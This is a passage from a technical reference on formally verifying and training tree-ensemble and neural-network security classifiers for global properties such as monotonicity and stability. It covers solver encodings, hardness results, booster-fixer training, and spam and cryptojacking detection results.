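A solver handles larger programs in a similar way, fixing variables one at a time and abandoning a branch once the remaining inequalities rule out a violation. The encoding also has to match the classifier that runs. Kumar, who checked XGBoost models of earthquake damage, reports that XGBoost stores a constant base score separately from the trees and rounds numbers to 32 bits, so an encoding has to include both. Kumar confirmed every counterexample by running it through the original model. A false proof is harder to notice because it comes with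 no example to run. Gurobi also works with rounded numbers and small tolerances, so it could miss a tiny violation, whereas Kumar's solver, Z3, calculates exactly.

### Encoding the other properties

Checking stability changes only the final inequalities. The tests on all other features must agree for x and x′, and the violation is F(x) − F(x′) > c. Swapping x and x′ covers the case where F(x′) is larger. For high confidence, the violation is F(x) ≥ 3.89 and F(x′) < 0, where x and x′ may differ only in low-cost features. For redundancy, Chen and colleagues add a choice between feature groups, and the solver may change only the features that choice allows.

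The small neighbourhood property depends on how far apart two inputs are, which the original tests don't record. Chen and colleagues therefore add two shifted tests for each threshold η, at η − σε and η + σε. In the earlier example, account age may change by up to 40 days, so if x′ is younger than 30 days, x must be younger than 70 days. The program can enforce this by requiring "age below 70" to be true for x whenever "age below 30" is true for x′.

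The same program can also find the best guarantee instead of checking a threshold fixed in advance. The solver finds the largest F(x) for which some permitted change makes F(x′) negative. Those changes can't overturn any malicious verdict with a higher score. In the toy ensemble, changing the link share can't overturn a malicious verdict with a score above 0.9. This guarantee covers the ten-day-old account that scores 1.0, whereas the one from the stability constant of 1.3 did not.

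### Checking one tree at a time

A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so Kumar could check an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 5, trained with monotone constraints, one tree at a time. This took 0.6 seconds in total, while a single query about the whole ensemble, with two copies of the input, took 480 seconds to prove the same property. For an unconstrained model, the solver found counterexamples to each of Kumar's four rules within a second, so finding one violation can be much quicker than ruling out all of them.

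A single tree is easy to check because it has few leaves. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32, so a program can compare all 496 pairs. A pair matters if the two leaves' ranges overlap on every feature except the chosen one, because an input can then move between them by changing only that feature. Ten such trees together, however, have up to 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of leaves.

A defender can start with the quick check on each tree and run the full program only if some tree fails. The full program is needed then because a monotone ensemble can contain trees that aren't monotone.

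A sum of stable trees is also stable. If changing a feature moves the output of tree t by at most cₜ, it moves the sum by at most c₁ + … + c_N. Limiting each of N trees to c/N therefore guarantees a constant c for the sum, as does any other set of limits that adds up to c. With c = 8 and ten trees, the equal limit is 0.8 per tree.

Chen and colleagues describe a faster training option that enforces stability only on the newest tree and leaves earlier trees fixed. In explaining it, they don't mention that the trees' stability constants add up. If ten trees are each 8-stable, their sum is only guaranteed to be 80-stable. This doesn't undermine their reported models, which they checked as whole ensembles.

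Per-tree limits can also be stricter than necessary. With both thresholds at 50%, changing the link share can shift tree A's output by up to 2 and tree B's by up to 0.5, so the limits add up to 2.5. But the ensemble's output never shifts by more than 2, because the two effects have opposite signs.

The high-confidence property depends on the total score, so no single tree can satisfy or violate it. But the property follows from a bound on how far the score can drop, and that bound can be split across trees. With ten trees, the property holds if permitted changes lower each tree's output by at most 0.389.

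### Why whole ensembles are hard to check

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call an ensemble sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features can change some input's label. They prove that deciding whether an ensemble is sensitive is NP-hard, even for a single feature and trees of depth 3. A fast general method for this problem would also solve thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and routing, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

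The proof turns a logic problem into a tree ensemble. The problem is to decide whether all the clauses in a list can be satisfied at once, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three statements is true. Each clause becomes a tree that returns a small positive value if the clause is satisfied and −1 if it isn't, so the total is positive only if every clause is satisfied. One extra clause consists only of a new yes-or-no feature. Switching this feature can change the label only if some input satisfies all the other clauses, so a sensitivity check would solve the problem.

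Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, extend the hardness result to trees of depth 1, which contain a single test each. A short construction shows how such simple trees can be hard to check. Take some whole numbers and a target T, and ask whether some of the numbers add up to exactly T. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Give each number its own yes-or-no feature and a tree that returns the number if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. Add a tree that returns 1 if another feature z is on and 0 otherwise, and a constant of −T − ½. If the selected numbers add up to S, the score is

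F(x) = S − T − ½ + z.

Turning z on changes the label only if S = T. If S is smaller than T, the score is negative whether z is on or off, and if S is larger, the score is positive. Checking whether the ensemble is sensitive to z therefore solves the subset-sum problem.

The same ensemble is easy to check for monotonicity and stability. Turning z on always adds 1 to the score, because the other trees contribute the same amount whether z is on or off. Checking whether the label can change is harder because it depends on whether the other features can bring the score close to 0. In deeper trees, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so this shortcut no longer works.

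Hardness results concern the worst case, and solvers often do better on trained models. Ahmad and colleagues write the check as pseudo-Boolean constraints, linear inequalities over yes-or-no variables, for solvers that combine arithmetic with logical deduction. They report that their method is about ten times as fast as earlier tools. Varshney and colleagues returned to integer programming and improved the encoding enough to handle ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8.

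A designer can also train models that are easier to check. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, studies ensembles in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature are far apart, so that a small change to a feature can affect only one tree. Checking an input's local robustness then takes polynomial time if every feature has its own limit on how far it can move, but remains NP-hard if the limit applies to the number of changed features or the total change. The method assumes small changes, so it doesn't help with low-cost features, which an attacker can move across every threshold.

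### Confidence margins and realistic counterexamples

A plain sensitivity check treats all label changes alike. In an example from Ahmad and colleagues, a small ensemble recommends television shows. One feature can change its score from −1.1 to 0.7, while another can change it from 10.1 to −9.9. To separate such cases, they add a margin p and count only pairs in which one confidence is at least 0.5 + p and the other is at most 0.5 − p. With p = 0.2, only the second pair counts.

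For a malware detector, this margin has the same drawback as the symmetric confidence property of Athavale and colleagues. With p = 0.2, the check misses an attack that lowers a file's confidence from 0.99 to 0.4.

Varshney and colleagues also direct their search towards counterexamples that resemble the training data, which are more useful for understanding a model's faults. For a security guarantee, finding no counterexamples of this kind proves less than finding none at all, because attackers have a reason to produce files unlike those in the training data.

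### Counting violations

One counterexample doesn't show how common violations are. Naik and colleagues therefore count the boxes from which a permitted change moves the score by more than a chosen gap. In their nine-box example, two boxes qualify for a gap of 80. Their tool, XCount, estimates the count for larger ensembles. In their experiments, they set the tool to come within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability.

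XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, while the best competing method solved 721. The problems had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. XCount solved fewer than half of those with more than 400 thresholds.

These experiments allowed an input to cross only one threshold of the chosen feature, but an attacker who controls a low-cost feature can cross all of them. A feature with 20 thresholds has 21 patterns, so allowing any change means comparing 210 pairs of patterns instead of the 20 that differ in one test.

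The counts are most useful for comparing versions of a model. Naik and colleagues trained models on income data with different strengths of L1 regularisation, a penalty that discourages unnecessary splits. Stronger regularisation generally reduced the number of sensitive boxes and had little effect on predictive performance. But the counts treat every box equally, including tiny ones and ones that no real input reaches.

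Zhao and colleagues weight boxes by size instead. Their tool handles the largest boxes first, which quickly tightens its bounds. They tested it on ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3.

### Glitches

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for erratic behaviour called glitches. A glitch consists of three nearby inputs that differ in one feature, where the score falls and then rises, or rises and then falls, as that feature increases. For example, a detector might flag an account with a link share of 60%, pass it at 61% and flag it again at 62%. In a model that predicts breast cancer, Chandra and colleagues found that the estimated risk briefly dropped as a measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

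A monotone model has no glitches, since its score never changes direction. The converse is false, because an attacker can still evade a glitch-free model if its score falls steadily as they add content. A search for glitches can therefore point to features that need constraints, but it can't replace a monotonicity check.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given sharpness is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues use an integer program with three copies of the input, and they report that it handles ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8. On one benchmark model, the Gurobi solver found glitches in 68 features, proved that seven had none and ran out of time on one. The completed checks took 716 seconds on average. Z3 completed none of the 76 checks within the 5,000-second limit.

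In 2021, Chen and colleagues' verifier automatically checked the monotonicity of tree ensembles, though of only ten trees. Chandra and colleagues later wrote that no known tool does this.

### Two copies of a neural network

Neural networks have no thresholds on single features, but each ReLU unit is either on and passes its weighted sum through, or off and outputs 0. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function. Athavale and colleagues (2024) verify properties of pairs of inputs by treating two copies of a network as one larger network. A verifier then searches for two permitted inputs whose outputs break the property.

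The small network from the start of this reference shows how this works. It outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the property is that raising x₂ to x₂′ never lowers the output. The first unit can be treated as on in both copies, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The second unit is on when x₁ > x₂, which leaves four cases:

| Second unit before | Second unit after | Change in the output |
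|---|---|---|
| On | On | None, since the output is 2x₁ both times |
| Off | Off | A rise from x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + x₂′ |
| On | Off | From 2x₁ to x₁ + x₂′, which is no lower because x₂′ ≥ x₁ |
| Off | On | Impossible, since it needs x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂′ < x₁ |

No case lowers the output, which proves the property.

The number of cases doubles with every unit whose mode isn't known in advance, and the second copy doubles the number of such units. A network with 50 of them has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases when paired with its copy. Verifiers skip most cases by calculating bounds on each unit's input, but these bounds are less effective for global properties because far fewer units have a fixed mode when the input can be anything than when it is limited to small changes around a single file.

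Bounding each copy separately also discards the relation between the two. The small network's output lies between 0 and 2 in both copies, so separate bounds allow a fall of up to 2, although the output never falls. A tool can avoid this loss by tracking the difference between the copies, as the 2026 tool of Athavale and colleagues does. That tool also handles far larger networks than its predecessors.

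Athavale and colleagues also add a confidence threshold. For a detector with one score, the threshold is a linear inequality such as F(x) ≥ 3.89. Networks with several classes usually calculate confidence with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of one class's score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Naik and colleagues note that the 2024 method replaces softmax with a linear approximation. Such an approximation must never treat a confident input as unconfident, because the verifier would then skip inputs that the property covers.

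*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* tries to find the smallest safe margin for a neural network, which corresponds to the largest score that an attacker can overturn in a tree ensemble. If the solver runs out of time, its upper bound on that margin still gives a valid guarantee, though possibly for fewer inputs.

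## Logic ensembles and booster-fixer training

When a classifier fails a check, the counterexample shows which inputs cause the problem. Chen and colleagues use counterexamples to correct the classifier during training. To make this easier, they replaced the sum of trees with a more flexible sum of rules, called a logic ensemble.

### Rules that can overlap

A logic ensemble is a list of clauses, each of the form

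B₁ ∧ B₂ ∧ … ∧ Bₘ → R.

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each B is an atom, a test αxⱼ < β on a single feature. A clause adds its value R to the score only if the input passes every test in the clause. Training can change α, β and R in every clause. A negative α reverses the test, so −x < −0.5 is true when x is above 0.5.

A tree written with one clause per leaf is a logic ensemble in which every input satisfies exactly one clause. In general, an input can satisfy several clauses or none. Take three clauses for Twitter accounts:

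- more than half of the tweets contain links → 1
- the account is younger than 30 days → 2
- the account posts more than 10 mentions a day → 4

An account can satisfy any combination of these, so its score can be any whole number from 0 to 7. A tree with three leaves has at most three different outputs, and a single tree needs eight leaves to give all eight scores.

Chen and colleagues call logic ensembles more expressive than trees with the same number of atoms and clauses. The advantage is only in size, because a sum of trees can reproduce any logic ensemble. A clause with m atoms can be written as a tree with m + 1 leaves, all but one of which return 0.

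The more important difference for training is that each clause has its own copy of each threshold it uses. In a tree, the leaves on either side of a split share one threshold. When those leaves become separate clauses, training can move the two copies independently.

### Boosting, checking and fixing

The training method alternates between two parts. The booster enlarges the classifier, and the fixer repairs its property violations. One round works as follows:

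1. The booster, XGBoost, adds a tree to the ensemble without regard to any property.
2. The verifier checks each property over all inputs. If every property holds, the round ends.
3. For each property that fails, the verifier returns a pair of inputs that breaks it, and the fixer turns the pair into a constraint on the clause values.
4. The trainer smooths the rules and trains them for one epoch, a single pass through the training data, while keeping the clause values within all the constraints collected so far.
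5. The trainer turns the smoothed model back into exact rules and returns to step 2.

The fixer follows a method from program synthesis, where a generator proposes a program and a checker returns an input on which the program fails. After the last round, Chen and colleagues keep the model with the highest validation AUC.

The verifier checks the whole sum, so the fixer, unlike per-tree constraints, can leave a non-monotone tree alone if the other trees outweigh it.

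Chen and colleagues illustrate one cycle with a small cryptojacking detector. Its two features are whether a page runs WebAssembly, a format for fast code in the browser, and how many web workers, or background threads, it starts. One clause adds −1.99 to the score of a page that has no WebAssembly and at most one worker. The required property is that more workers never lower the score.

The verifier found a violation among pages with WebAssembly, where increasing the number of workers from one to three lowered the score. The page with one worker satisfies only the clause with value R₁, and the page with three satisfies only the clause with value R₂, so the violation means R₁ > R₂. The fixer therefore added the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂. After one epoch of training under this constraint, the verifier proved the property.

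The constraint fixes every pair of pages that satisfies the same two clauses, not just the original counterexample. In a neural network, correcting one counterexample doesn't guarantee that any others are fixed.

In the stability example, lowering the share of an account's tweets that contain links changed the two-feature Twitter account detector's score by 1.31, above the limit of 1. The account satisfies the clause with value R₃ before the change and the clause with value R₁ after it, so the fixer added the constraint |R₃ − R₁| ≤ 1. The detector still wasn't stable after one epoch and needed further cycles.

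### Smoothing the rules and projecting the values

Gradient descent trains a model by making small changes to its parameters that reduce the loss. It can't adjust the threshold in an exact rule, because a tiny change in the threshold usually leaves the score the same and occasionally makes it jump.

Chen and colleagues avoid this with continuous logic networks, which Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *CLN2INV* for a task in program verification. They replace each yes-or-no test with a steep curve between 0 and 1. For the test x < β, the curve is

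1/(1 + e^(B(x − β + ε))),

where B sets the steepness and ε shifts the curve slightly. Chen and colleagues use a B of 500 and an ε of 0.01. The curve gives 0.993 when x is 0.02 below the threshold, 0.5 when it is 0.01 below, and 0.007 at the threshold itself.

To combine the tests in a clause, the trainer multiplies their values. If two tests have values of 0.4 and 0.5, the product is 0.2 and rises with either value. Another common formula for "and", max(0, a + b − 1), gives 0 for these values and stays at 0 after a small increase in either, so its gradient is zero and can't guide training. Ryan and colleagues proved that as ε shrinks and B·ε grows without limit, the smoothed formula approaches 1 where the exact formula is true and 0 where it is false.

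With a curve this steep, only training examples very close to a threshold can move it. The thresholds in the examples suggest that the features keep their original units. If so, a threshold of 1.5 web workers barely moves, because the nearest possible counts, 1 and 2, are half a unit away. A threshold on a ratio, such as 0.285 for the link share, can move if some training accounts have ratios close to it.

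The trainer uses projected gradient descent. Each gradient step changes the parameters to reduce classification errors, and a projection then moves the clause values to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint. If a step in the cryptojacking example left R₁ at 1.2 and R₂ at 0.8, the projection would set both to 1.0. In the stability example, it would reduce a remaining gap of 1.31 to 1 by lowering the larger value and raising the smaller one by 0.155 each.

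To make the model exact again, the trainer keeps α, β and R and drops the curves and the products. The verifier checks this exact model, which is also the one the defender uses. An error from smoothing can therefore reduce accuracy or create a new violation, but it can't invalidate the final proof.

Chen and colleagues write that training ensures a counterexample no longer violates the property. This is true only while its two inputs satisfy the same clauses as before, and moving thresholds can change which clauses they satisfy. Suppose a detector has two clauses. One adds 0.5 when the link share is below 0.5, and the other adds 1.5 when it is 0.5 or more, so the detector is monotone in the link share. If training moves the first threshold to 0.49 and the second to 0.51, an account with a share of 0.5 satisfies neither clause and scores 0. Raising the share from 0.4 to 0.5 now lowers the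 score from 0.5 to 0, although the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂ still holds. The verifier therefore has to check the model again after every epoch.

### Which properties fit

The method can handle any property of the form

∀x₁, …, xₖ: μ(x₁, …, xₖ) ⇒ ν(F(x₁), …, F(xₖ)),

where μ is a condition on the inputs, ν is a condition on their scores, and the scores that satisfy ν form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

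Only the score condition affects the projection, because the input condition just limits which inputs the verifier can choose. Once the clauses that each input satisfies are known, each score is a sum of clause values, so a convex condition on the scores is also a convex condition on the clause values. The projection then has exactly one solution, the nearest point that satisfies the condition. Monotonicity, F(x) ≤ F(x′), and stability, |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c, are both convex.

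The high-confidence property, which requires F(x′) to be at least 0 whenever F(x) is at least 3.89, is not convex. The score pair (F(x), F(x′)) = (2, −2) satisfies it because 2 is below 3.89, and (10, 1) satisfies it because 1 is positive, but their midpoint, (6, −0.5), violates it.

The trainer therefore needs a convex condition that implies the property. One candidate is F(x′) ≥ 0, but it would force every input that satisfies the same clauses as x′ to be classified as malicious, even if later training moved x out of the confident range. Chen and colleagues instead bound the score drop, requiring F(x) − F(x′) < 3.89. This allows F(x) = 2 and F(x′) = −1, for example, which the first condition forbids. The reason they give for using the bound is that it eliminates counterexamples faster, not that it is convex.

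The verifier still checks the original property, so a finished detector may contain larger drops, as long as no permitted change takes a confident input's score below 0.

A ban on the glitches that Chandra and colleagues study doesn't fit the form either. As one feature rises across three inputs, the scores 2, 0, 0 never rise and the scores 0, 0, 2 never fall, so neither sequence contains a glitch. Their average, 1, 0, 1, falls and then rises.

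In principle, the input condition could be written to handle edits that change several features at once. For example, it could require that an attacker can get from x to x′ by posting tweets without links, which raises the tweet count and lowers the link ratio together. None of the properties Chen and colleagues trained has this form. Such a property would also be harder to check, because the number of tweets with links is the tweet count multiplied by the link ratio, and their integer program accepts only linear conditions.

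### What the method guarantees

The fixer finishes a round only when the verifier has proved every property for the exact model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the training worked.

The method isn't guaranteed to find a classifier, and it returns failure if no clause values satisfy all the collected constraints. It can't fail this way for the five properties that Chen and colleagues define, because setting every clause value to 0 satisfies every constraint. A classifier with those values would give every input a score of 0 and so label everything malicious.

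Training can fail for other supported properties. Suppose a defender requires some accounts to score at least 1 and others at most −1. If two accounts, one of each kind, satisfy the same clauses, they get the same score, so no clause values can meet both requirements. A test in another tree might separate them, but the algorithm stops before adding that tree.

Chen and colleagues also state, without proof, that the algorithm always terminates. The claim follows from how the constraints work, even though the thresholds move and the same pair of inputs can break a property again after the first correction.

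Each constraint refers to two sets of clauses, those that x satisfies and those that x′ satisfies, but not to thresholds. After each projection, the clause values satisfy every constraint collected so far, so any new violation the verifier finds must involve a pair of clause sets not yet listed for that property. A model with a fixed number of clauses has finitely many such pairs, so the verifier must eventually find no more violations.

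This argument assumes that the verifier always finishes and that the projection satisfies the constraints exactly. If the projection leaves a tiny violation, the verifier could keep returning the same pair of clause sets.

The argument also gives no useful bound on running time. Ten trees of depth 5 have up to 320 clauses, so there are up to 2³²⁰ possible sets of clauses and more than 10¹⁹² pairs of sets.

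Termination also does not ensure a useful classifier, because old constraints stay on the list. In the example with the gap between 0.49 and 0.51, the fixer would add the constraint R₁ ≤ 0. If later training closed the gap, the constraint would no longer be needed but would still apply. In the worst case, outdated monotonicity constraints could accumulate until they forced every clause value to 0. In practice, Chen and colleagues obtained 15 verified detectors, most with moderate losses in detection.

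### Shortcuts that shrink the search

Searching for counterexamples takes up most of the training time, so Chen and colleagues use several shortcuts.

The simplest approach is to limit the time for each search, starting at 30 seconds. If the solver finds a counterexample in that time, training continues with the new constraint. If it finds neither a counterexample nor a proof, the limit grows exponentially. This suits early training, when violations are common and easy to find. The time limit doesn't weaken the guarantee, because an unfinished search never counts as a proof.

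Training can optionally use property boosting, which enforces monotonicity or stability only on the newest tree, so the verifier checks a much smaller model. For stability, each tree then needs its own share of the constant. Property boosting also rejects any tree that breaks the property on its own, whereas checking the whole sum allows such a tree if the other trees outweigh it.

For the high-confidence property, the booster uses feature scheduling and builds the first six trees without low-cost features. Changing a low-cost feature can't affect the score of these trees, so they satisfy the property without repair. The last four trees can use every feature, and the fixer repairs the whole classifier. Low-cost features can therefore influence the score only through the last four trees, which may limit how much the detector learns from them.

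For the spam account detector with all five properties, Chen and colleagues schedule properties in a similar way over six rounds:

| Round | Features the booster may use | Properties that need no repair for the new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | those that no property singles out | all, according to Chen and colleagues |
| 2 and 3 | all except low-cost features | high confidence and redundancy |
| 4 and 5 | all except monotone features | monotonicity |
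| 6 | all | none |

The claim for the first round is too strong. The small neighbourhood property limits the effect of small changes in every feature, so a first tree whose score jumped by more than 5 at some threshold would violate it. This is probably harmless, since a single boosted tree rarely makes such large jumps and the fixer checks all five properties in the last round.

Scheduling also seems to help accuracy. The detector with all five properties had a higher AUC than the one trained for monotonicity alone, and Chen and colleagues credit scheduling for the difference.

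### Turning a property into a loss

Another way to use properties in training is to add a penalty for violating them. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) do this in *DL2*, which translates a logical statement about a neural network into a loss that is 0 exactly when the statement is true. The statement a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0). DL2 adds the losses of two statements joined by "and" and multiplies the losses of two statements joined by "or".

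DL2 can express the high-confidence property directly, because it is an "or" statement: either F(x) is below 3.89 or F(x′) is at least 0. Apart from a small term for the case where F(x) is exactly 3.89, the loss is

max(F(x) − 3.89, 0) · max(−F(x′), 0).

For scores of 5 and −1 it is 1.11. The condition on the scores doesn't have to be convex here, because DL2 updates the network's weights by gradient descent on the loss, without projecting them.

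However, the loss measures only the inputs it is given. For each training example, DL2 therefore uses projected gradient descent to search the permitted region for a nearby input that breaks the property, then trains the network on what it finds. Fischer and colleagues report large improvements. On images of handwritten digits, the share of test cases that satisfied a limit on how steeply the outputs change rose from 0% to 100%. At 100%, their search found no violations near the test images, but this doesn't prove that none exist.

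Chen and colleagues used DL2 to train classifiers for their own properties and found counterexamples for every model that detected spam links on Twitter. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) extends the approach to properties that hold over whole regions of the input space, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives the translation from logic to loss a formal basis. A defender who wants a guarantee still has to verify the network after training.

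Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) designed *ART*, a training method whose loss can also serve as a proof. For a box of inputs, ART calculates bounds on the network's outputs and uses the worst violation within those bounds as the loss. If the loss is 0, no input in the box can violate the property.

The introductory example for ART is a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object. The network must never ignore an object in front of the car that is stationary or moving closer, so the score for "report" has to exceed the score for "ignore". For the relevant speeds and angles, the initial bounds were −4.25 to 6.25 for "report" and 0.125 to 7.625 for "ignore". In the worst case, the "report" score was 11.875 below the "ignore" score. Some of this gap was due to loose bounds, so ART repeatedly split the box of inputs into smaller ones with tighter bounds and kept adjusting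 the weights. After 11 iterations and 76 boxes, the loss was 0.

Lin and colleagues report that ART produced provably correct versions of all 36 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system that had violated their safety properties. Chen and colleagues' statement that ART's loss never reached 0 in its experiments is therefore wrong for this benchmark. On the other benchmark, vehicle collision prediction, ART proved 481 of 500 properties. All of these properties concern single inputs within a limited range, so the experiments don't show whether ART could train for monotonicity or stability, which compare two inputs.

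Lin and colleagues also tried training eight of the aircraft networks on counterexamples from a verifier, an approach similar to the fixer's. After 20 epochs, this had failed to enforce the properties in most cases, probably in part because the counterexamples only contributed to a loss, so nothing forced the network to satisfy the properties on them. The fixer's constraints, by contrast, are binding, and each covers all inputs that satisfy the same clauses.

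### Repairing a trained network

Fu and colleagues designed REGLO for defenders who already have a neural network and do not want to train a new model. It limits how far the network's output can move when every feature changes slightly or, as in stability, when one chosen feature changes by any amount.

REGLO uses an integer program to search for regions of the input space where the network's output has a steep slope, rather than for pairs of inputs. If changing the input by a distance d moves the output by more than ε, the slope must exceed ε/d somewhere between the two inputs. In a ReLU network, the slope is constant within each region where the same units are on.

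REGLO then looks for the smallest change to the last layer's weights that brings every such region within the limit. Changing only the last layer leaves the boundaries between regions in place, which avoids the fixer's problem with moving thresholds and makes the repair a convex problem. A solution always exists, since setting the last layer's weights to 0 makes the output constant. But a repair can make another region too steep, so REGLO repeats the search until no region is too steep.

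For ReLU networks, Fu and colleagues prove that this process ends and that the repaired network satisfies the property. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, so in several experiments they repaired only 30 randomly sampled regions. The proof doesn't cover that version.

On credit data, the goal was for a change in an applicant's age to move the output by at most 0.01. The repair reduced the largest movement that a gradient attack found from 1.31 to 0.028, which is still above the limit. The guaranteed bound was 0.29. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6%.

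Fu and colleagues also compared REGLO with the booster-fixer code on the three datasets of Chen and colleagues, using a property like small neighbourhood. REGLO took between 3 seconds and 9 minutes per dataset and satisfied the property on all three. The booster-fixer code took over two hours on two datasets. On spam accounts it had not finished after 24 hours, but Chen and colleagues report a median of 29 hours for that dataset. REGLO's spam account detector had a false positive rate of 9.2%, against 2.3% for the unfinished model, but it also caught more spam, so the two detectors are hard to compare. The test covered only one property. A limit on how far the output moves can't express monotonicity, which restricts the direction of the change, not its size.

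Fu and colleagues write that training methods in general cannot guarantee a property, because the loss may never reach 0. This is true of DL2 but not of booster-fixer training, which finishes a round only when it has a proof of the property.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity in an arbitrary trained network is as hard as certifying its robustness. It concludes that designers can reasonably either use networks that are monotone by construction or repair violations during training. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies provable repair to fairness properties.

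The closest successor to booster-fixer training is *SMiLE* (2025), which enforces general properties of pairs of inputs in arbitrary neural networks, with a full guarantee. Earlier methods often handled only one property, worked only for small ReLU networks, or gave no guarantee. SMiLE's accuracy is competitive with that of methods designed for a single property. With it, a defender would no longer be restricted to sums of rules, which the verifier and constraints of Chen and colleagues both depend on.

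## Results on Twitter spam, spam accounts and cryptojacking

Chen and colleagues tested booster-fixer training on three tasks: finding web pages that mine cryptocurrency in a visitor's browser, Twitter accounts that send spam, and spam links in tweets. For each task they trained ordinary detectors and verified ones on the same data. They compared the two to estimate how much the guarantees reduce performance.

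### The three datasets

The web pages come from *Outguard* (2019), which loaded websites in an instrumented browser and selected seven features to distinguish cryptojacking pages from others. *Seven Months with the Devils* (Lee, Eoff and Caverlee, 2011) ran 60 decoy accounts on Twitter for seven months and collected 36,000 suspected spam accounts.

The links come from a public dataset published in 2017. Many of its features describe the chain of redirects a link sends the reader through and the groups these chains form when connected. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), which shares three authors with the 2021 study, had to re-implement the 25 features, so results on its version are not directly comparable with those of the dataset's creators.

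| | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4,000 websites | 40,000 accounts | 422,672 links |
| Features | 7 | 15 | 25 |
| Low-cost features | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Stability constant c | 0.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Small neighbourhood | ε = 0.2, c = 0.5 | ε = 0.1, c = 50 | ε = 1.5, c = 10 |
| Also required | monotonicity, high confidence | monotonicity, high confidence, redundancy | monotonicity, high confidence |
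| Median training time | 25 minutes | 29 hours | 3 days |

The baselines were ordinary XGBoost models and neural networks, several kinds of monotone model, and networks trained with DL2, which turns a property into a penalty. The models were small. The XGBoost spam account detector had ten trees, and the detector with all five properties took six rounds of boosting.

### Spam accounts

The table gives the main results for the two Twitter tasks. The last column converts each FPR into the number of legitimate inputs the detector would flag out of 100,000.

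| Detector | TPR | FPR | False alarms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts: ordinary XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | 2,300 |
| Accounts: logic ensemble, all five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% | 2,400 |
| Links: ordinary XGBoost | 99.0% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Links: monotone XGBoost | 99.4% | 1.7% | 1,700 |
| Links: logic ensembles, range | 92.9–97.6% | 2.8–5.4% | 2,800–5,400 |

Enforcing all five properties together on the spam account classifier lowers TPR by 5.4 percentage points and barely raises false alarms. The share of spam accounts it misses rises from 13.0% to 18.4%, an increase of about 40%.

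The public version of this dataset has 4,000 test accounts, according to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, and about half of them are spam. The 0.1-point difference in FPR therefore amounts to about two legitimate accounts, which could easily be chance. The difference in TPR amounts to about 110 spam accounts. That is more than four times the standard error expected from sampling the test accounts, so the loss is real for these two models.

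It is less clear whether the properties themselves cause the loss. The logic ensemble trained for monotonicity alone had an even lower AUC than the one trained for all five properties. Yet every classifier that satisfies all five is also monotone, so the best monotone classifier can't be worse than the best one with all five. The monotone logic ensemble therefore fell well short of what was possible because of its training procedure. Monotone XGBoost is further evidence that monotonicity need not cause a large loss, since it caught about 86.7% of the spam accounts, almost as many as the ordinary model.

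The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the baseline. The ordinary XGBoost detector labelled 92.2% of the test accounts correctly, and the five-property detector labelled about 89.5% correctly, based on the figures in the table. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reports about 95% accuracy on this dataset for an ordinary boosted ensemble with tuned training settings. The five-property detector is more than five points less accurate than that model, instead of fewer than three. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody tuned the verified detector as thoroughly, but a company that adds the five guarantees to a well-tuned detector could lose more accuracy than the 2021 paper reports.

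### Spam links

On the harder task of classifying links, each logic ensemble caught less spam than ordinary XGBoost and raised between 1,300 and 3,900 more false alarms per 100,000 legitimate links.

If 5,000 of 100,000 links were spam, ordinary XGBoost would catch 4,950 of them and flag 1,425 legitimate links. A best case for the logic ensembles, which combines their highest TPR and lowest FPR even if these belong to different detectors, would catch 4,880 spam links and flag 2,660 legitimate ones. Reviewers would then see nearly twice as many false alarms and slightly less spam.

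Monotone XGBoost did much better. It caught slightly more spam than the ordinary model at a slightly higher FPR, roughly the effect of lowering the threshold a little. It is also monotonic by construction, so it needs no verifier. A defender who wants only monotonicity therefore gains nothing from booster-fixer training on this dataset. That training is useful for the other properties, which XGBoost has no setting to enforce.

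Chen and colleagues don't report a spam link detector that satisfies all their requirements at once. The median training run on this dataset took three days, which may be one reason. Training a separate detector for each property doesn't combine their protections, because an attacker faces only the one the defender deploys. A spammer facing the monotone detector, for example, can still use a low-cost feature that the detector leaves unconstrained.

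All these figures use a threshold of 0, but security teams often choose a threshold that keeps false alarms to a number they can handle. Raising a logic ensemble's threshold until its FPR fell to 1.5% would also lower its TPR, so the gap at the same FPR is probably larger than the table shows.

Raising the threshold can also invalidate some guarantees. Monotonicity, stability and small neighbourhood still hold, because they restrict only the difference between two scores. High confidence and redundancy require that a confident input keep a score of at least 0. If the threshold is now 1, an input whose score drops from 5 to 0.5 satisfies the original property but gets past the detector. A team that moves the threshold would have to run the verifier again.

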